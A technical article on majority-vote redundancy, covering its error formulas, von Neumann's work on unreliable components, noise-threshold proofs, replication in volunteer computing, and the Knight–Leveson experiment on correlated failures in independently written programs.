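# Majority-vote redundancy: what it costs, how much error it removes, and why it fails against adversarial agents

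## How a majority vote of three trades cost for error

Majority-vote redundancy is a way to make a computation more reliable. Several components carry out the same computation, and the system accepts the answer most of them give. Engineers have used it in computer circuits, in spacecraft and in networks of volunteers' home computers, and researchers now use it with language models. The basic version uses three runs, so it takes three times as much computation as a single run. If each run goes wrong with a small probability ε, the majority goes wrong with probability about 3ε², so an error rate of one in a hundred becomes roughly three in ten thousand.

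The mathematician John von Neumann analysed this kind of voting in 1952 for machines built from unreliable parts, and the AI researcher Paul Christiano later started from the same method to make a learned system's harmful outputs rarer. The formula covers faults as different as a burnt-out transistor and an agent that is trying to cause harm, as long as its assumptions hold. Those assumptions are easiest to see after the derivation.

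A copy, or replica, is one of several components (circuits, programs, trained models or agents) given the same task. The voter is the component that receives the copies' outputs and returns the majority answer. The error rate, ε, is the probability that a single copy gives a wrong or harmful output. Failures are independent if one copy's failure does not change the probability that another fails. Two machines on the same power supply do not fail independently, because one power cut stops both, though two machines on separate supplies may come close.

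### The formula for three copies

Take a question with two possible answers, three copies that each err independently with probability ε, and a voter that never fails. The majority is wrong in two cases. Either exactly two copies err, which can happen in three ways (any one of the three may be the correct one) and has probability 3ε²(1 − ε), or all three err, with probability ε³. The two cases exclude each other, so their probabilities add:

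3ε²(1 − ε) + ε³ = 3ε² − 2ε³

*The Use of Triple-Modular Redundancy to Improve Computer Reliability* (Lyons and Vanderkulk, 1962) derives the same result using the probability that a module works. In triple modular redundancy, or TMR, three copies of a module send their answers to a voter, which passes on the answer that at least two of them give. If each module works with probability R, the three modules with a vote work with probability 3R² − 2R³. Replacing R with 1 − ε shows that the two results agree.

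| Error rate of one copy (ε) | Error rate of the majority of three | Effect of voting |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.000002998 | 334 times smaller |
| 0.01 | 0.000298 | 34 times smaller |
| 0.1 | 0.028 | 3.6 times smaller |
| 0.3 | 0.216 | 1.4 times smaller |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | none |
| 0.6 | 0.648 | 1.08 times larger |

Every row uses three runs, but the benefit depends on how reliable each copy already is. For small ε, the vote reduces the error by a factor of about 1/(3ε), so making ε ten times smaller makes that factor ten times larger. Lyons and Vanderkulk concluded that redundancy is useful mainly for systems that are already reliable.

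A majority vote of three reduces error only when each copy's error rate, ε, is below one half. The error of a single copy minus the error of the vote is ε(1 − ε)(1 − 2ε), which is positive below ε = 0.5 and negative above it. Above 0.5, wrong copies usually outvote correct ones. Malaiya (2020), in a set of course slides titled *Reliability Analysis Pt 2*, applies the same condition to politics, writing that majority rule works only if individuals are more likely to decide rightly than wrongly.

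A module with a constant failure rate and no repair becomes more likely to have failed the longer it runs, so its ε eventually passes the threshold of one half, and from then on the trio is less reliable than a single module. Malaiya calculates that the trio's mean time to failure is only 5/6 of the single module's. Triplication is still useful for short missions. If modules fail once a year on average, a trio stays above 95 percent reliability for 0.145 years, compared with 0.05 years for a single module.

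### More copies, in one vote or in nested votes

The same reasoning works for any odd number of copies, n = 2k + 1. The majority is wrong when at least k + 1 copies err. Write C(n, j) for the number of ways to choose j copies out of n. The error rate of the vote is then the sum, over j from k + 1 to n, of

C(n, j) ε^j (1 − ε)^(n − j)

When ε is small, the first term of this sum is much larger than the others, so the sum is approximately C(n, k+1) ε^(k+1). Each extra pair of copies raises the exponent by one.

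| Arrangement | Leading term | Error at ε = 0.1 | Error at ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 copies | 3ε² | 0.028 | 2.98 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 5 copies | 10ε³ | 0.0086 | 9.85 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 7 copies | 35ε⁴ | 0.0027 | 3.42 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 9 copies, one vote | 126ε⁵ | 0.00089 | 1.22 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 9 copies, three votes of three, then a vote on the results | 27ε⁴ | 0.0023 | 2.66 × 10⁻⁷ |

More voters help above the threshold and hurt below it, as the Condorcet jury theorem of 1785 shows. Shapley and Grofman's *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies* (1984) states the theorem for independent voters. As their number grows, the probability of a correct majority rises towards 1 if each is right more than half the time, and falls towards 0 if each is right less than half the time.

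The number of copies needed to reach a given target depends heavily on each copy's error rate, ε. In *Noise Quantification and Control in Circuits via Strong Data-Processing Inequalities*, Sun (2025) proves that for ε below one half, the error of a vote among 2k + 1 copies is at most (4ε(1 − ε))^k. For a target of one error in a million, this bound guarantees that 11 copies are enough at ε = 0.01 and 29 at ε = 0.1. These numbers are slightly higher than necessary, since the exact sum gives 7 and 23. At ε = 0.4, the bound gives 679. Voting can in principle rescue copies that are barely better than a coin toss, but hardly anyone would use that many.

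The last two rows of the table use the same nine copies and the same budget, but the nested vote's error rate is about 2.6 times as high at ε = 0.1 and 22 times as high at ε = 0.01. A single vote of nine survives any four errors, while the nested vote fails if two land in one group and two in another. There are three ways to choose the two groups and three ways to choose the pair within each, so 27 of the 126 possible patterns of four errors are fatal. The nested vote also survives 27 patterns of five errors that would defeat the single vote, those with three errors in one group and one in each of the others. But when ε is below one half, any particular pattern of four errors is more likely than any particular pattern of five. The nested vote's error rate is therefore higher by exactly 27ε⁴(1 − ε)⁴(1 − 2ε), which is positive for every ε between zero and one half.

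No other way of combining the nine answers would beat the single majority vote either. Shapley and Grofman show that if voters err independently and both answers are equally likely beforehand, the best possible rule gives each voter a weight of log(p/(1 − p)), where p is that voter's probability of being right. Equally good copies therefore get equal weights, which makes the best rule a simple majority vote.

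Boland, Proschan and Tong (1989), in *Modelling dependence in simple and indirect majority systems*, compare nested voting with a single vote and call the nested form an indirect majority system. Computer scientists call it recursive majority, which *Parity Decision Tree Complexity is Greater Than Granularity* (2018) defines as a tree of three-way votes any number of levels deep. With d levels there are 3^d copies, and the leading power of ε in the error is 2^d, so each further level squares the error and multiplies it by at most three. With 27 copies, the error is of order ε⁸ for three nested levels and ε¹⁴ for a single vote.

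Without independence, voting by district can be more accurate than a single vote. Shapley and Grofman construct a case with nine voters in three districts, where one unknown voter in each district is always wrong and the other two are each right with probability 0.9. Voting by district is then correct with probability 0.905, and a single vote of all nine with probability 0.886. The example is artificial, but it shows that the single vote's advantage depends on the independence assumption as much as on the number of copies.

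### Running the third copy only on disagreement

Three runs are often one more than necessary. If the first two copies agree, they already form a majority of three, and nothing the third returns can change the outcome. So the system can run two copies, accept the answer if they match, and run a third only if they differ. For yes/no questions the third copy must side with one of the first two, and the final answer is always the one that a full vote of three would have given. The error rate therefore stays at 3ε² − 2ε³. Two copies disagree when exactly one of them errs, which has probability 2ε(1 − ε), so the average cost is

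2 + 2ε(1 − ε) runs

The average is 2.18 runs at ε = 0.1 and 2.02 at ε = 0.01. It is highest at ε = 0.5, where it reaches 2.5. Reliable copies rarely need the third run, so their average is close to two runs instead of three.

Volunteer computing projects adopted this rule because their machines are unreliable and their workloads are huge. Einstein@Home, which searches for pulsars on the public's computers, required three results per job in its first year and later only two matching results, with another run if they disagreed, according to *The Einstein@Home search for radio pulsars and PSR J2007+2722 discovery* (2013). The BOINC platform, which runs many such projects, has the same procedure built in. *SETI@home* (2025), an account of the search for extraterrestrial radio signals, reports that the procedure worked well against overheated processors, software bugs and volunteers who faked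 results to earn credit, and that it halved the project's effective computing power.

Projects then reduced the computation per job further. With adaptive replication, described in *BOINC* (2019), the server counts each machine's consecutive confirmed results and gradually stops checking machines with good records, which brings the average close to one run per job. This saving comes from relying on a machine's reputation instead of a vote. Brun, Edwards and colleagues objected in *Smart Redundancy for Distributed Computation* (2011) that a malicious machine can earn a good reputation and then misuse it.

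Brun and colleagues call the general form of the run-on-disagreement rule progressive redundancy. It starts with the smallest number of copies that could form a majority and adds more only if no answer has a majority yet. They also propose iterative redundancy, which keeps running copies until one answer leads the other by a fixed margin d. Only the margin matters because opposing votes cancel out. A split of 106 to 100 is as strong evidence as a unanimous 6 to 0. With a margin of two, the system stops if the first two copies agree, and otherwise runs two more and checks again. The error rate falls to ε²/(ε² + (1 − ε)²), or roughly ε², compared with roughly 3ε² for a majority vote of three.

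| Rule | Average runs, ε = 0.1 | Error, ε = 0.1 | Average runs, ε = 0.01 | Error, ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always run three | 3 | 0.028 | 3 | 0.000298 |
| Third run on disagreement | 2.18 | 0.028 | 2.02 | 0.000298 |
| Run until one answer leads by two | 2.44 | 0.012 | 2.04 | 0.000102 |

The savings are larger when the copies are less reliable. For copies that err 30 percent of the time and a target reliability of 0.97, Brun and colleagues calculate that the full vote needs 19 runs, progressive redundancy 14.2 and the fixed margin 9.4. They tested the rules on 200 machines of the PlanetLab research network, which they made return wrong answers 30 percent of the time. The measured numbers of runs and reliabilities fitted the formulas once they allowed for some unplanned failures. Because the experimenters injected most of the errors themselves, the fit is better evidence for the arithmetic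 than for any claim about how machines fail on their own.

Rules that save computation by running fewer copies take longer to respond, because they have to wait for the first answers to determine whether more are needed, whereas a full vote starts every copy at once. In simulations by Brun and colleagues, the average response took between 1.4 and 2.5 times as long under progressive redundancy. This delay matters little for a project with millions of jobs in the queue, because its machines work on other jobs in the meantime. For a controller that has to act within milliseconds, running all three copies at once may well be worth the extra computation.

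Having more than two possible answers mostly helps a majority vote, because faulty copies can then disagree with each other. Every faulty copy returns "no" when asked whether 2² equals 4, but faulty copies asked for the value of 2² may return different wrong numbers, in which case no wrong answer gets a majority. The formula for yes/no questions therefore gives the worst case. However, three copies can now return three different answers, and the system needs a rule for that. It can report a failure or, like Einstein@Home, keep running copies until enough results match. Sometimes it can vote on smaller pieces of the answer. Course notes from Florida State University give the example of three circuits that output 0110, 1110 and 0111. No two outputs match, but a vote on each digit separately returns 0110, the correct output, even though two circuits are faulty.

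### What the calculation assumes

The quadratic gain depends on five conditions:

- The voter is sound. It never miscounts and never breaks. Malaiya considers this reasonable if the voter is much simpler than the modules it judges.
- The copies fail independently. Good copies will of course agree most of the time, since all of them track the truth, so the exact requirement, as Berend and Kontorovich, in *Consistency of weighted majority votes*, state it, is independence once the true answer is fixed.
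- Every good copy sees the same input and gives the same answer. Even honest computers can differ in the last digits of a long calculation, and *BOINC* describes functions that projects supply to decide when two results count as equal.
- Each copy is better than chance on every input. The ε in the formula is the error rate on the input at hand. A low average over many inputs is not enough, because on any input where ε exceeds one half the vote makes the result worse.
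- A bad copy can do nothing except vote. It hands the voter one answer, and it has no other way to affect the voter, the other copies or the world outside.

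## 1952–1962: voting when the voters can fail too

A vote among three copies cuts a small error rate ε to about 3ε² if the voter never fails. In a real circuit, the voter is made of the same kind of parts as the copies, so it sometimes passes on the wrong answer even when the majority is right. Adding more voters and taking a vote among them only moves the problem, because an unreliable component has to count those votes too. In *Von Neumann's Contributions to Automata Theory* (1958), Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, compared this difficulty to the old question of who will watch the watchman.

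In five lectures at the California Institute of Technology, titled *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, von Neumann (1952) worked out how much voting helps when the voters can fail too. His machines are networks of simple components, each with yes/no inputs and one yes/no output. Every component, including the voters, gives the wrong output with probability ε, independently of the others.

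Errors accumulate in such a network. One of von Neumann's examples is a component that stores a bit by feeding its output back into itself. Each cycle multiplies the bit's advantage over a coin toss by 1 − 2ε. With ε = 0.005, the probability that the bit is right after 500 cycles is only 0.503. Von Neumann called the result irrelevant rather than incorrect, since the output no longer has anything to do with the input.

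Redundancy can stop this decay, but it cannot make a single output arbitrarily reliable. Some component has to produce the final output, and that component errs with probability ε, so the whole machine errs at least that often, however many copies feed that component.

### A voter with its own error rate

If each of three copies is independently wrong with probability η, the majority is wrong with probability 3η² − 2η³, as before. The voter's output is wrong if the majority is wrong and the voter works, or if the majority is right and the voter fails. Adding the two probabilities gives

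ε + (1 − 2ε)(3η² − 2η³)

For small error rates this is roughly ε + 3η², the voter's own error rate plus a quadratic term from the copies. If each copy is a single component as reliable as the voter, then η = ε and voting raises the error rate slightly, from ε to about ε + 3ε². Voting helps when each copy is a larger piece of machinery that fails much more often than the voter. For example, if the copies have an error rate of 0.1 and the voter has an error rate of 0.001, the combined error rate is 0.029.

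Von Neumann then considered repeating the vote, so that the error rate after one round becomes η in the next. Each round needs three independent copies of everything before it, so five rounds take 243 copies of the original signal. The table starts from signals that are wrong 30 percent of the time.

| Error rate of each voter (ε) | After 1 round | After 2 rounds | After 5 rounds | In the long run |
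|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.222 | 0.133 | 0.011 | 0.0103 |
| 0.08 | 0.261 | 0.222 | 0.135 | 0.107 |
| 0.2 | 0.330 | 0.353 | 0.400 | 0.5 |

The bottom row behaves differently because its voters introduce errors faster than the votes remove them. The lead, u = 1 − 2η, is the probability of a right signal minus the probability of a wrong one. A perfect vote of three multiplies the lead by (3 − u²)/2, which is close to 1.5 when the lead is small and lower when it is large. The voter's own errors then multiply it by 1 − 2ε. A small lead can therefore grow only if 1.5(1 − 2ε) is greater than 1, so ε must be below 1/6. If ε is 1/6 or more, every round shrinks the lead, and the probability of a right signal approaches 1/2.

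If ε is below 1/6, the error rate settles at the point where the two effects balance:

η₀ = ½(1 − √((1 − 6ε)/(1 − 2ε))), or about ε + 3ε² for small ε

Any starting error rate below one half leads to this value. The copies therefore need only be right more than half the time, as with a perfect voter, but a three-input voter must be right more than five times out of six.

### Why the full construction was impractical

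The recursion describes components that only vote, whose three inputs would all agree if nothing had failed. The inputs to a component that computes something can differ even when nothing has failed, so a single wrong input can make its output wrong. Von Neumann bounded the error rate of such a component by ε + 3η, which is always larger than η. Computing raises the error rate, so a working machine has to alternate it with voting, which lowers the rate.

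His construction proceeds one layer at a time. To make a network reliable, take away its last layer of components, build three reliable versions of what remains, vote on each of their outputs, and put the last layer back. Let η₁ be the highest error rate the design allows at any output. Voting lowers η₁ to about ε + 3η₁², and the last layer raises it again to at most ε + 3(ε + 3η₁²). The design works if the result is no larger than η₁:

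4ε + 9η₁² ≤ η₁

This simplified condition has a solution only if ε is at most 1/144, or 0.0069. Von Neumann solved the exact version and found a limit of 0.0073, at which the machine's outputs are wrong up to 6 percent of the time. For outputs to be wrong at most 2 percent of the time, ε has to be 0.0041 or less. He added that more rounds of voting per layer would raise the limit of 0.0073, but that the limit of 1/6 was essential to the method.

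The construction needs too many components to be usable, and von Neumann called it impractical. Each additional layer requires three copies of everything before it, so a network whose longest chain has μ components needs about 3^μ of them. A chain of 160 steps, which he did not consider long for an ordinary calculation, would take about 2 × 10⁷⁶ components, somewhat more than the estimated number of electrons in the universe.

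### Bundles of lines instead of single lines

Von Neumann's alternative, multiplexing, replaces every line with a bundle of N lines that carry the same signal. A bundle means yes if nearly all of its lines carry a yes, and no if nearly none do. Anything in between counts as a malfunction. A failed component spoils only one line out of thousands, so no single component limits the reliability of the output. The drawback is that the output is itself a bundle, which whatever uses the result still has to read correctly.

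N components work side by side to compute with bundles, each taking one line from every input bundle. If two bundles outvote a third, the fraction of wrong lines in the result is typically the sum of the fractions in the two winning bundles. A few such steps would push a bundle into the undecided zone, so the machine needs a restoring step after each computing step.

The restoring step splits each of the bundle's N lines into three, rearranges the 3N lines, and sends them in groups of three to N majority components. If a fraction α of the incoming lines is wrong, the fraction of wrong outgoing lines is about 3α² − 2α³, before counting failures of the majority components. A bundle with 7 percent wrong lines comes out with about 1.4 percent. This is the same formula as for three copies, but here it gives the fraction of wrong lines in a bundle instead of the probability that one line is wrong.

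The rearrangement is necessary because without it each majority component would receive three copies of the same line and return that line unchanged, right or wrong. A random permutation gives each component lines with different origins, whose errors are close to independent. The permutation matters even more in a machine with feedback. If every line returned to the component it came from, the bundle would amount to N separate small circuits, each as likely to lose its signal as a single circuit. Von Neumann thought it plausible that most complicated permutations would work. He proposed one that shifts the binary digits of each line's number, but he did not prove that it worked.

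He calculated the bundle sizes needed for machines made of NAND gates, two-input components that return no only when both inputs are yes. Multiplexing works with these gates only if ε is below 0.0107. With ε = 0.005, he estimated that a multiplexed operation fails with probability 0.027 for bundles of 1,000 lines, 4 × 10⁻⁶ for 5,000 and 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ for 10,000. A computer with 2,500 vacuum tubes, each acting every five microseconds, would need bundles of about 14,000 lines to run for eight hours between errors. Making the bundles 25 percent larger would make it 1,600 times more reliable.

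Using bundles of N lines multiplies the number of components by 3N, or roughly 60,000 for the bundles of 20,000 lines that von Neumann thought typical of demanding uses. He judged this impractical for the technology of 1952, though not unreasonable for something with parts as small and numerous as neurons. But the factor grows slowly with the size of the machine. *Reliable Computation in the Presence of Noise* (Pippenger, 1986) explains that von Neumann's argument implies a network of order L log L gates to replace one of L perfect gates, and that Dobrushin and Ortyukov later proved this rigorously. They also found functions for which the logarithmic factor is unavoidable. Pippenger showed that a constant factor is enough for almost all functions.

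### The dependence that von Neumann set aside

Permuting the lines removes the dependence between errors that the wiring creates, but it doesn't stop components from failing together because of a shared cause. At the start of his treatment of error, von Neumann wrote that it would be "a good deal more realistic" to let malfunctions depend on each other and on the state of the network, but he assumed independence "for the present occasion". Near the end of the lectures he also called a constant ε unrealistic, since a component's failure rate may vary with its inputs, its history and its surroundings. He did not attempt the calculation without these assumptions. Decades later, researchers measured how strongly failures in separately written programs depend on each other.

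Some dependence between failures does no harm. Pippenger assumed only that each gate works with at least a certain probability, whatever the inputs are and whichever other gates have failed. If that probability is at least 0.984 and the inputs are reliable enough, alternating voting and computing steps can compute any function with an error rate below 5 percent, using about twice as many layers as a perfect machine would. The assumption allows failure rates to vary, but it excludes a strong common cause. If one copy's failure makes it likely that its neighbour has failed too, the neighbour's probability of working falls below 0.984 in that situation, and the guarantee no longer applies.

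### What later proofs established about the limit of 1/6

Von Neumann showed that repeated majority votes fail when ε is 1/6 or more, but not that every other design fails too. Pippenger's *Reliable computation by formulas in the presence of noise* (1988) gave the first proof that some failure rate below one half defeats every design, according to Evans and Schulman's *On the Maximum Tolerable Noise of k-Input Gates for Reliable Computation* (2003). The proof covers formulas, which are circuits where each gate's output feeds only one other gate. For gates with k inputs, it rules out reliable computation when ε is at least 1/2 − 1/(2k), which is 1/3 for three inputs. Reliable here means only that the output's error rate stays below some fixed value under one half, however complicated the function.

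Hajek and Weller (1991), in *On the Maximum Tolerable Noise for Reliable Computation by Formulas*, closed the gap between 1/6 and 1/3. They considered the simpler task of carrying one bit through many layers of gates, and proved that at ε = 1/6 or above, no three-input gate preserves the bit better than a majority gate. Von Neumann's recursion shows that even majority gates lose the bit over many layers at these noise levels. A formula can have only a limited number of inputs near its output, so if a function depends on enough variables, at least one of them must pass through many layers. The formula's answer then approaches a coin toss for some inputs. For ε below 1/6, they gave a construction that computes every function reliably.

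That construction needs gates that fail with a probability of exactly ε, and the designer has to know ε. Hajek and Weller called such gates "reliably unreliable". Their proof keeps the error rate of each signal close to a known value, so even a gate that failed less often than expected could make the calculation wrong. If ε is only an upper limit on the failure rate, the best guarantee they could cite covered values of ε up to 0.08415. The limit in that case therefore lies between 0.08415 and 1/6.

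More inputs per gate raise the limit. Evans and Schulman proved that for formulas whose gates have an odd number of inputs k, the exact threshold is

1/2 − 2^(k−2) / (k · C(k−1, (k−1)/2))

The formula gives 0.167 for three inputs, 0.233 for five and 0.271 for seven, and it approaches one half as k grows. In the lectures, von Neumann thanked the physicist Murray Gell-Mann for discussions in 1951. Gell-Mann recalled in an interview with Web of Stories that his group had hoped to build a reliable computer from units that work only slightly more than half the time. If the voters are equally poor, the theorem implies that a formula built from gates that fail 49 percent of the time would need about 3,900 inputs per gate.

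The noise threshold is lower for gates with fewer inputs. In *On the Maximum Tolerable Noise for Reliable Computation by Formulas*, Evans and Pippenger (1998) found a threshold of (3 − √7)/4, or about 0.0886, for formulas made of two-input NAND gates. *Noise threshold for universality of 2-input gates* (2007) extended this result to formulas with any two-input gates.

The exact limits are less clear for circuits in which one gate may feed several others. An earlier bound by Evans and Schulman, which Sun still cited in 2025, rules out reliable computation when the gate error rate is above (1 − 1/√k)/2, where k is the number of inputs per gate. For three-input gates this is 0.211, so these results don't settle whether reliable computation is possible at error rates between 1/6 and 0.211.

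These thresholds all concern yes/no signals. *Reliable computation by large-alphabet formulas in the presence of noise* (Tan, Ho and Chuang, 2023) covers signals with q possible values and gates that, when they fail, return each wrong value equally often. As the number of inputs per gate grows, the tolerable failure rate approaches (q − 1)/q, which is 0.9 for ten values. Gates can therefore be wrong most of the time and still produce a reliable result, as long as their errors are spread evenly over the nine wrong values.

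### Voting on each module instead of the whole computer

Ten years after von Neumann's lectures, Lyons and Vanderkulk studied a more practical version of the problem, in which parts break permanently instead of misfiring at random. They were designing for spacecraft and military equipment that nobody could repair during operation. A typical requirement was 95 percent reliability over about a hundred hours, but that was roughly the mean time to failure of computers of the period. Without redundancy, every component would have had to last twenty times as long.

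A computer with a constant failure rate survives one mean time to failure with probability 0.37. Because this is below one half, triplicating the whole computer lowers that probability to about 0.31.

The remedy is to divide the computer into modules, triplicate each module, and vote between one module and the next. Two broken parts then stop the machine only if they belong to different copies of the same module, whereas three whole computers fail as soon as any two contain a broken part. Each copy of a module has its own voter on its input, so a failed voter affects only that copy, and the next vote can correct the resulting error.

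An approximate calculation shows how many modules to use. Over one mean time to failure, each of m equal modules fails with probability of about 1/m. If its voter fails with probability v, a copy and its voter together fail with probability of about 1/m + v. A trio fails with about three times the square of that, and there are m trios, so the whole machine fails with probability of about

3m(1/m + v)² = 3/m + 6v + 3mv²

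More modules reduce 3/m but increase 3mv², because every module adds voters. The sum reaches its minimum, 12v, when m = 1/v, where a module is exactly as unreliable as a voter. Lyons and Vanderkulk considered v = 0.001 reasonable for the circuits of the time. The best number of modules is then 1,000, and the machine fails with probability 0.012. They worked out the cases of 67 and 1,000 modules, and the other redundant designs in the table follow from the same formulas.

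| Design | Size relative to one computer | Reliability over one mean time to failure |
|---|---|---|
| One computer, no redundancy | 1 | 0.37 |
| Three whole computers | 3 | 0.31 |
| 67 triplicated modules | 3.2 | 0.95 |
| 500 triplicated modules | 4.5 | 0.987 |
| 1,000 triplicated modules | 6 | 0.988 |
| 2,000 triplicated modules | 9 | 0.987 |

Almost all the benefit comes from the first few dozen divisions. With 67 modules, the voters add only about 7 percent to the size of the triplicated machine, and reliability rises from 0.37 to 0.95. With 1,000 modules, the voters take up as much equipment as the modules, which doubles the size from three computers to six. No number of modules raises reliability above 0.988. With perfect voters, 60 modules would be enough for 0.95, and further division would bring reliability arbitrarily close to 1.

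Real computers do not divide so neatly into modules. Lyons and Vanderkulk gave the example of a timing pulse generator, a very reliable module that sends its output to many others. Putting a voter at every receiving module would take many voters to check a part that rarely fails. Three voters at the generator's output work better, unless the larger load makes them much more likely to fail than ordinary voters (about 3.5 times as likely, in one of their examples). If the generator is more reliable than a voter, triplicating the generator without voters is better still.

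On long missions, a single generator can be better than three without voters. When one of the three fails, it disables one copy of every module it drives, and the next failure among the remaining copies stops the machine. If the generators are equally reliable, a single one is better once the mission lasts longer than about a fifth of the mean time to failure of the modules they drive.

Lyons and Vanderkulk tested these rules by simulation on an IBM 704 computer. Their program broke randomly chosen components of a hypothetical machine, one after another, until the machine failed. A design that used the rules to decide which units to triplicate was more reliable than designs that triplicated all of the unvoted units or none of them. They also simulated an idealised machine with equal modules and voters throughout, but thought such a design was rarely achievable in practice. In every run, the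 program chose each component to break independently of earlier failures, so no single cause could disable two copies of a module at once.

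## 1977–1990: separately written programs that fail together

Three copies of one program contain the same design mistakes, so when an input triggers a mistake, all three return the same wrong answer and voting cannot correct it. In 1977, Algirdas Avizienis, a computer scientist at UCLA, and his colleague Liming Chen proposed a remedy called N-version programming. Separate teams write N programs from one specification without consulting each other, and the system votes on their outputs. Avizienis and Chen hoped the teams would make different mistakes, so that the programs would rarely fail on the same input.

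Engineers soon put pairs of such programs into service. Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, mention the slat and flap controls of the Airbus A310 and railway signalling around Gothenburg, where the signals turned red if the two programs disagreed. Some advocates also expected voting to save money, because each program could be less reliable than one running alone would have to be. One suggestion was to buy the versions by mail order from hobbyists. All of this assumed that the programs would fail independently, which nobody had tested rigorously.

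### Twenty-seven programs and a million inputs

John Knight of the University of Virginia and Nancy Leveson of the University of California, Irvine, asked 27 students in advanced courses, nine at Virginia and 18 at Irvine, to each write the same program. The program reads simulated radar echoes, checks 15 geometric conditions and decides whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students could use any reference book but could not discuss the work with each other. Each program then had to pass 200 random tests, with a different set for each program so that the tests would not remove the same mistakes from all of them.

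Knight and Leveson ran the 27 programs on one million random inputs and compared the results with those of a 28th program, which had already been through several million tests. They counted a failure if any of a program's 241 yes/no outputs was wrong. The programs were individually very reliable. Six never failed, the worst failed 9,656 times, and the average failure rate was 0.0007.

Even independent programs sometimes fail on the same input by chance. If program i fails with probability pᵢ and failures are independent, the probability P₀ that none fails is the product of all the terms (1 − pᵢ), and the probability P₁ that exactly one fails is the sum of P₀pᵢ/(1 − pᵢ) over all the programs. Two or more fail with probability P = 1 − P₀ − P₁. *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), a post on the software blog Shape of Code, gives a prediction of about 127 coincident failures in a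 million inputs for the measured failure rates. Knight and Leveson observed 1,255. At least three programs failed together in 704 of these, and eight failed together on two inputs.

To test whether chance could explain the excess, they divided the difference between the observed count K and the expected count nP by the standard deviation:

z = (K − nP) / √(nP(1 − P))

With n equal to one million, z was 100.51, above the 2.33 needed to reject independence at the 99 percent level.

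Programs from both universities shared the failures, so similar teaching does not explain the result. One Virginia program failed on 323 inputs, and one Irvine program failed on all of them. The Irvine program failed on 936 inputs in total, so if the two programs had failed independently, the expected number of shared failures would be 0.3.

Knight and Leveson found 45 faults in the programs, and about half of them involved more than one program. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not when the computer rounds the numbers. When three points lie on a straight line, the angle they form can be either 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer checked for only one of the two. This mistake made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed whenever the second did. Simple slips,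 such as a wrong array index, tended to occur in only one program.

The experiment covered one small problem. Knight and Leveson concluded that N-version programming may be less reliable than calculations that assume independent failures predict, not that it was useless. They advised against using it where lives were at stake until there was more evidence.

### The critics and the reply

Avizienis and three of his former students, John Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph, criticised the experiment for years. Knight and Leveson quoted their objections and answered them one at a time in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* (1990).

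The main objection was that the students had worked too casually. Avizienis argued that a rigorous development process would have eliminated most of the faults before acceptance, and Joseph called 200 acceptance tests far too few. Knight and Leveson answered that the students had tested their own programs beforehand, and that the 200 tests served only to admit programs to the experiment. They also noted that the programs' average failure rate was 0.0007, compared with 0.27 in an earlier UCLA experiment by Kelly, though they conceded that Kelly's inputs may have been unusually difficult.

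The critics also claimed to have different results. A later UCLA experiment with six programs found only one identical pair among 82 faults removed before acceptance. But voting depends on whether programs fail on the same input, which a count of identical faults does not measure. Knight and Leveson found that seemingly unrelated faults, sometimes in different parts of two programs, could make the programs fail on the same inputs. The UCLA group had not published a test for independence.

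A third dispute concerned the specification, which was six pages long, compared with 64 at UCLA. Avizienis and Lyu thought such a small problem left little room for diversity. Knight and Leveson replied that UCLA's 64-page specification prescribed algorithms and intermediate results, which left the programmers fewer choices.

Joseph also objected to the definition of failure, because a vote returns a wrong result only if the wrong answers match. Knight and Leveson counted every case in which most of the programs failed, because the purpose of voting is to keep the system working. The appropriate definition depends on whether the system can safely stop when the programs disagree, as a railway can but an aircraft in flight cannot.

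The strongest evidence in the reply comes from a separate experiment led by NASA, in which four universities produced 20 programs by a method close to UCLA's. The analysis, which Kelly helped carry out, also rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently. A better process might still reduce coincident failures, but the critics had no data showing that it would.

### Why separate work does not give independent failures

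Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee of NASA had already explained how independently written programs can still fail together. In *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985), they imagine a large population of programmers who might have written the program. θ(x) is the share of them whose programs would fail on input x. It is close to zero for easy inputs and higher for difficult ones.

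Now choose two programs at random and run both on x. Because the programmers worked separately, both programs fail with probability θ(x)². Averaged over all inputs, the probability that both fail is

E[θ²] = p² + Var(θ)

where p is the average failure rate and Var(θ) is the variance of θ across inputs. Independence would give only p². The two are equal only if every input is equally difficult, apart from inputs that never occur in practice. Eckhardt and Lee thought this unlikely for real software. The students' experience supports them, since Knight and Leveson report that the programmers named surprisingly similar parts of the problem as the hardest.

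Even small differences in difficulty between inputs can make voting much less effective. In one example by Eckhardt and Lee, about 99 percent of inputs cause no failures in any program, and only 10 percent of programs fail on even the most difficult inputs. The average failure rate is 0.0002. If the programs failed independently, a majority vote of three would reduce the error rate by a factor of about 1,600. Averaging 3θ² − 2θ³ over the inputs, where θ is the fraction of programs that fail on a given input, gives a factor of only about 12. Getting the error rate below one in a billion takes 17 programs, compared with five if failures were independent.

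Voting still raises the chance of error on any input where more than half of programmers would write a program that fails, however good the average program is. Eckhardt and Lee prove that voting reduces the average error as long as there are no such inputs. They had no measurements of θ, so their examples show the possible effects of dependence between programs, not how much dependence real programs have.

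### How a common cause removes the quadratic gain

A simpler model makes the effect on the 3ε² formula easy to see. Suppose that a share β of each copy's failures comes from a common cause that hits all the copies at once, and that the rest are independent. The common cause occurs with probability βε, and no vote can correct it. Each copy also fails on its own with probability (1 − β)ε, and a vote of three handles those failures as usual. For small ε, the error rate of the vote is about

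βε + 3((1 − β)ε)²

With ε = 0.01 and β = 0.1, the first term is 0.001 and the second is 0.00024. The total is 0.0012, about four times the 0.0003 expected from independent copies. Because the first term is linear in ε, voting cannot reduce the error by more than a factor of 1/β, however reliable the copies are. The table gives the reduction in error from a vote of three.

| Error rate of one copy (ε) | No common cause | β = 0.01 | β = 0.1 |
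|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 33 times | 25 times | 8 times |
| 0.001 | 333 times | 77 times | 9.8 times |
| 0.0001 | 3,333 times | 97 times | 10 times |

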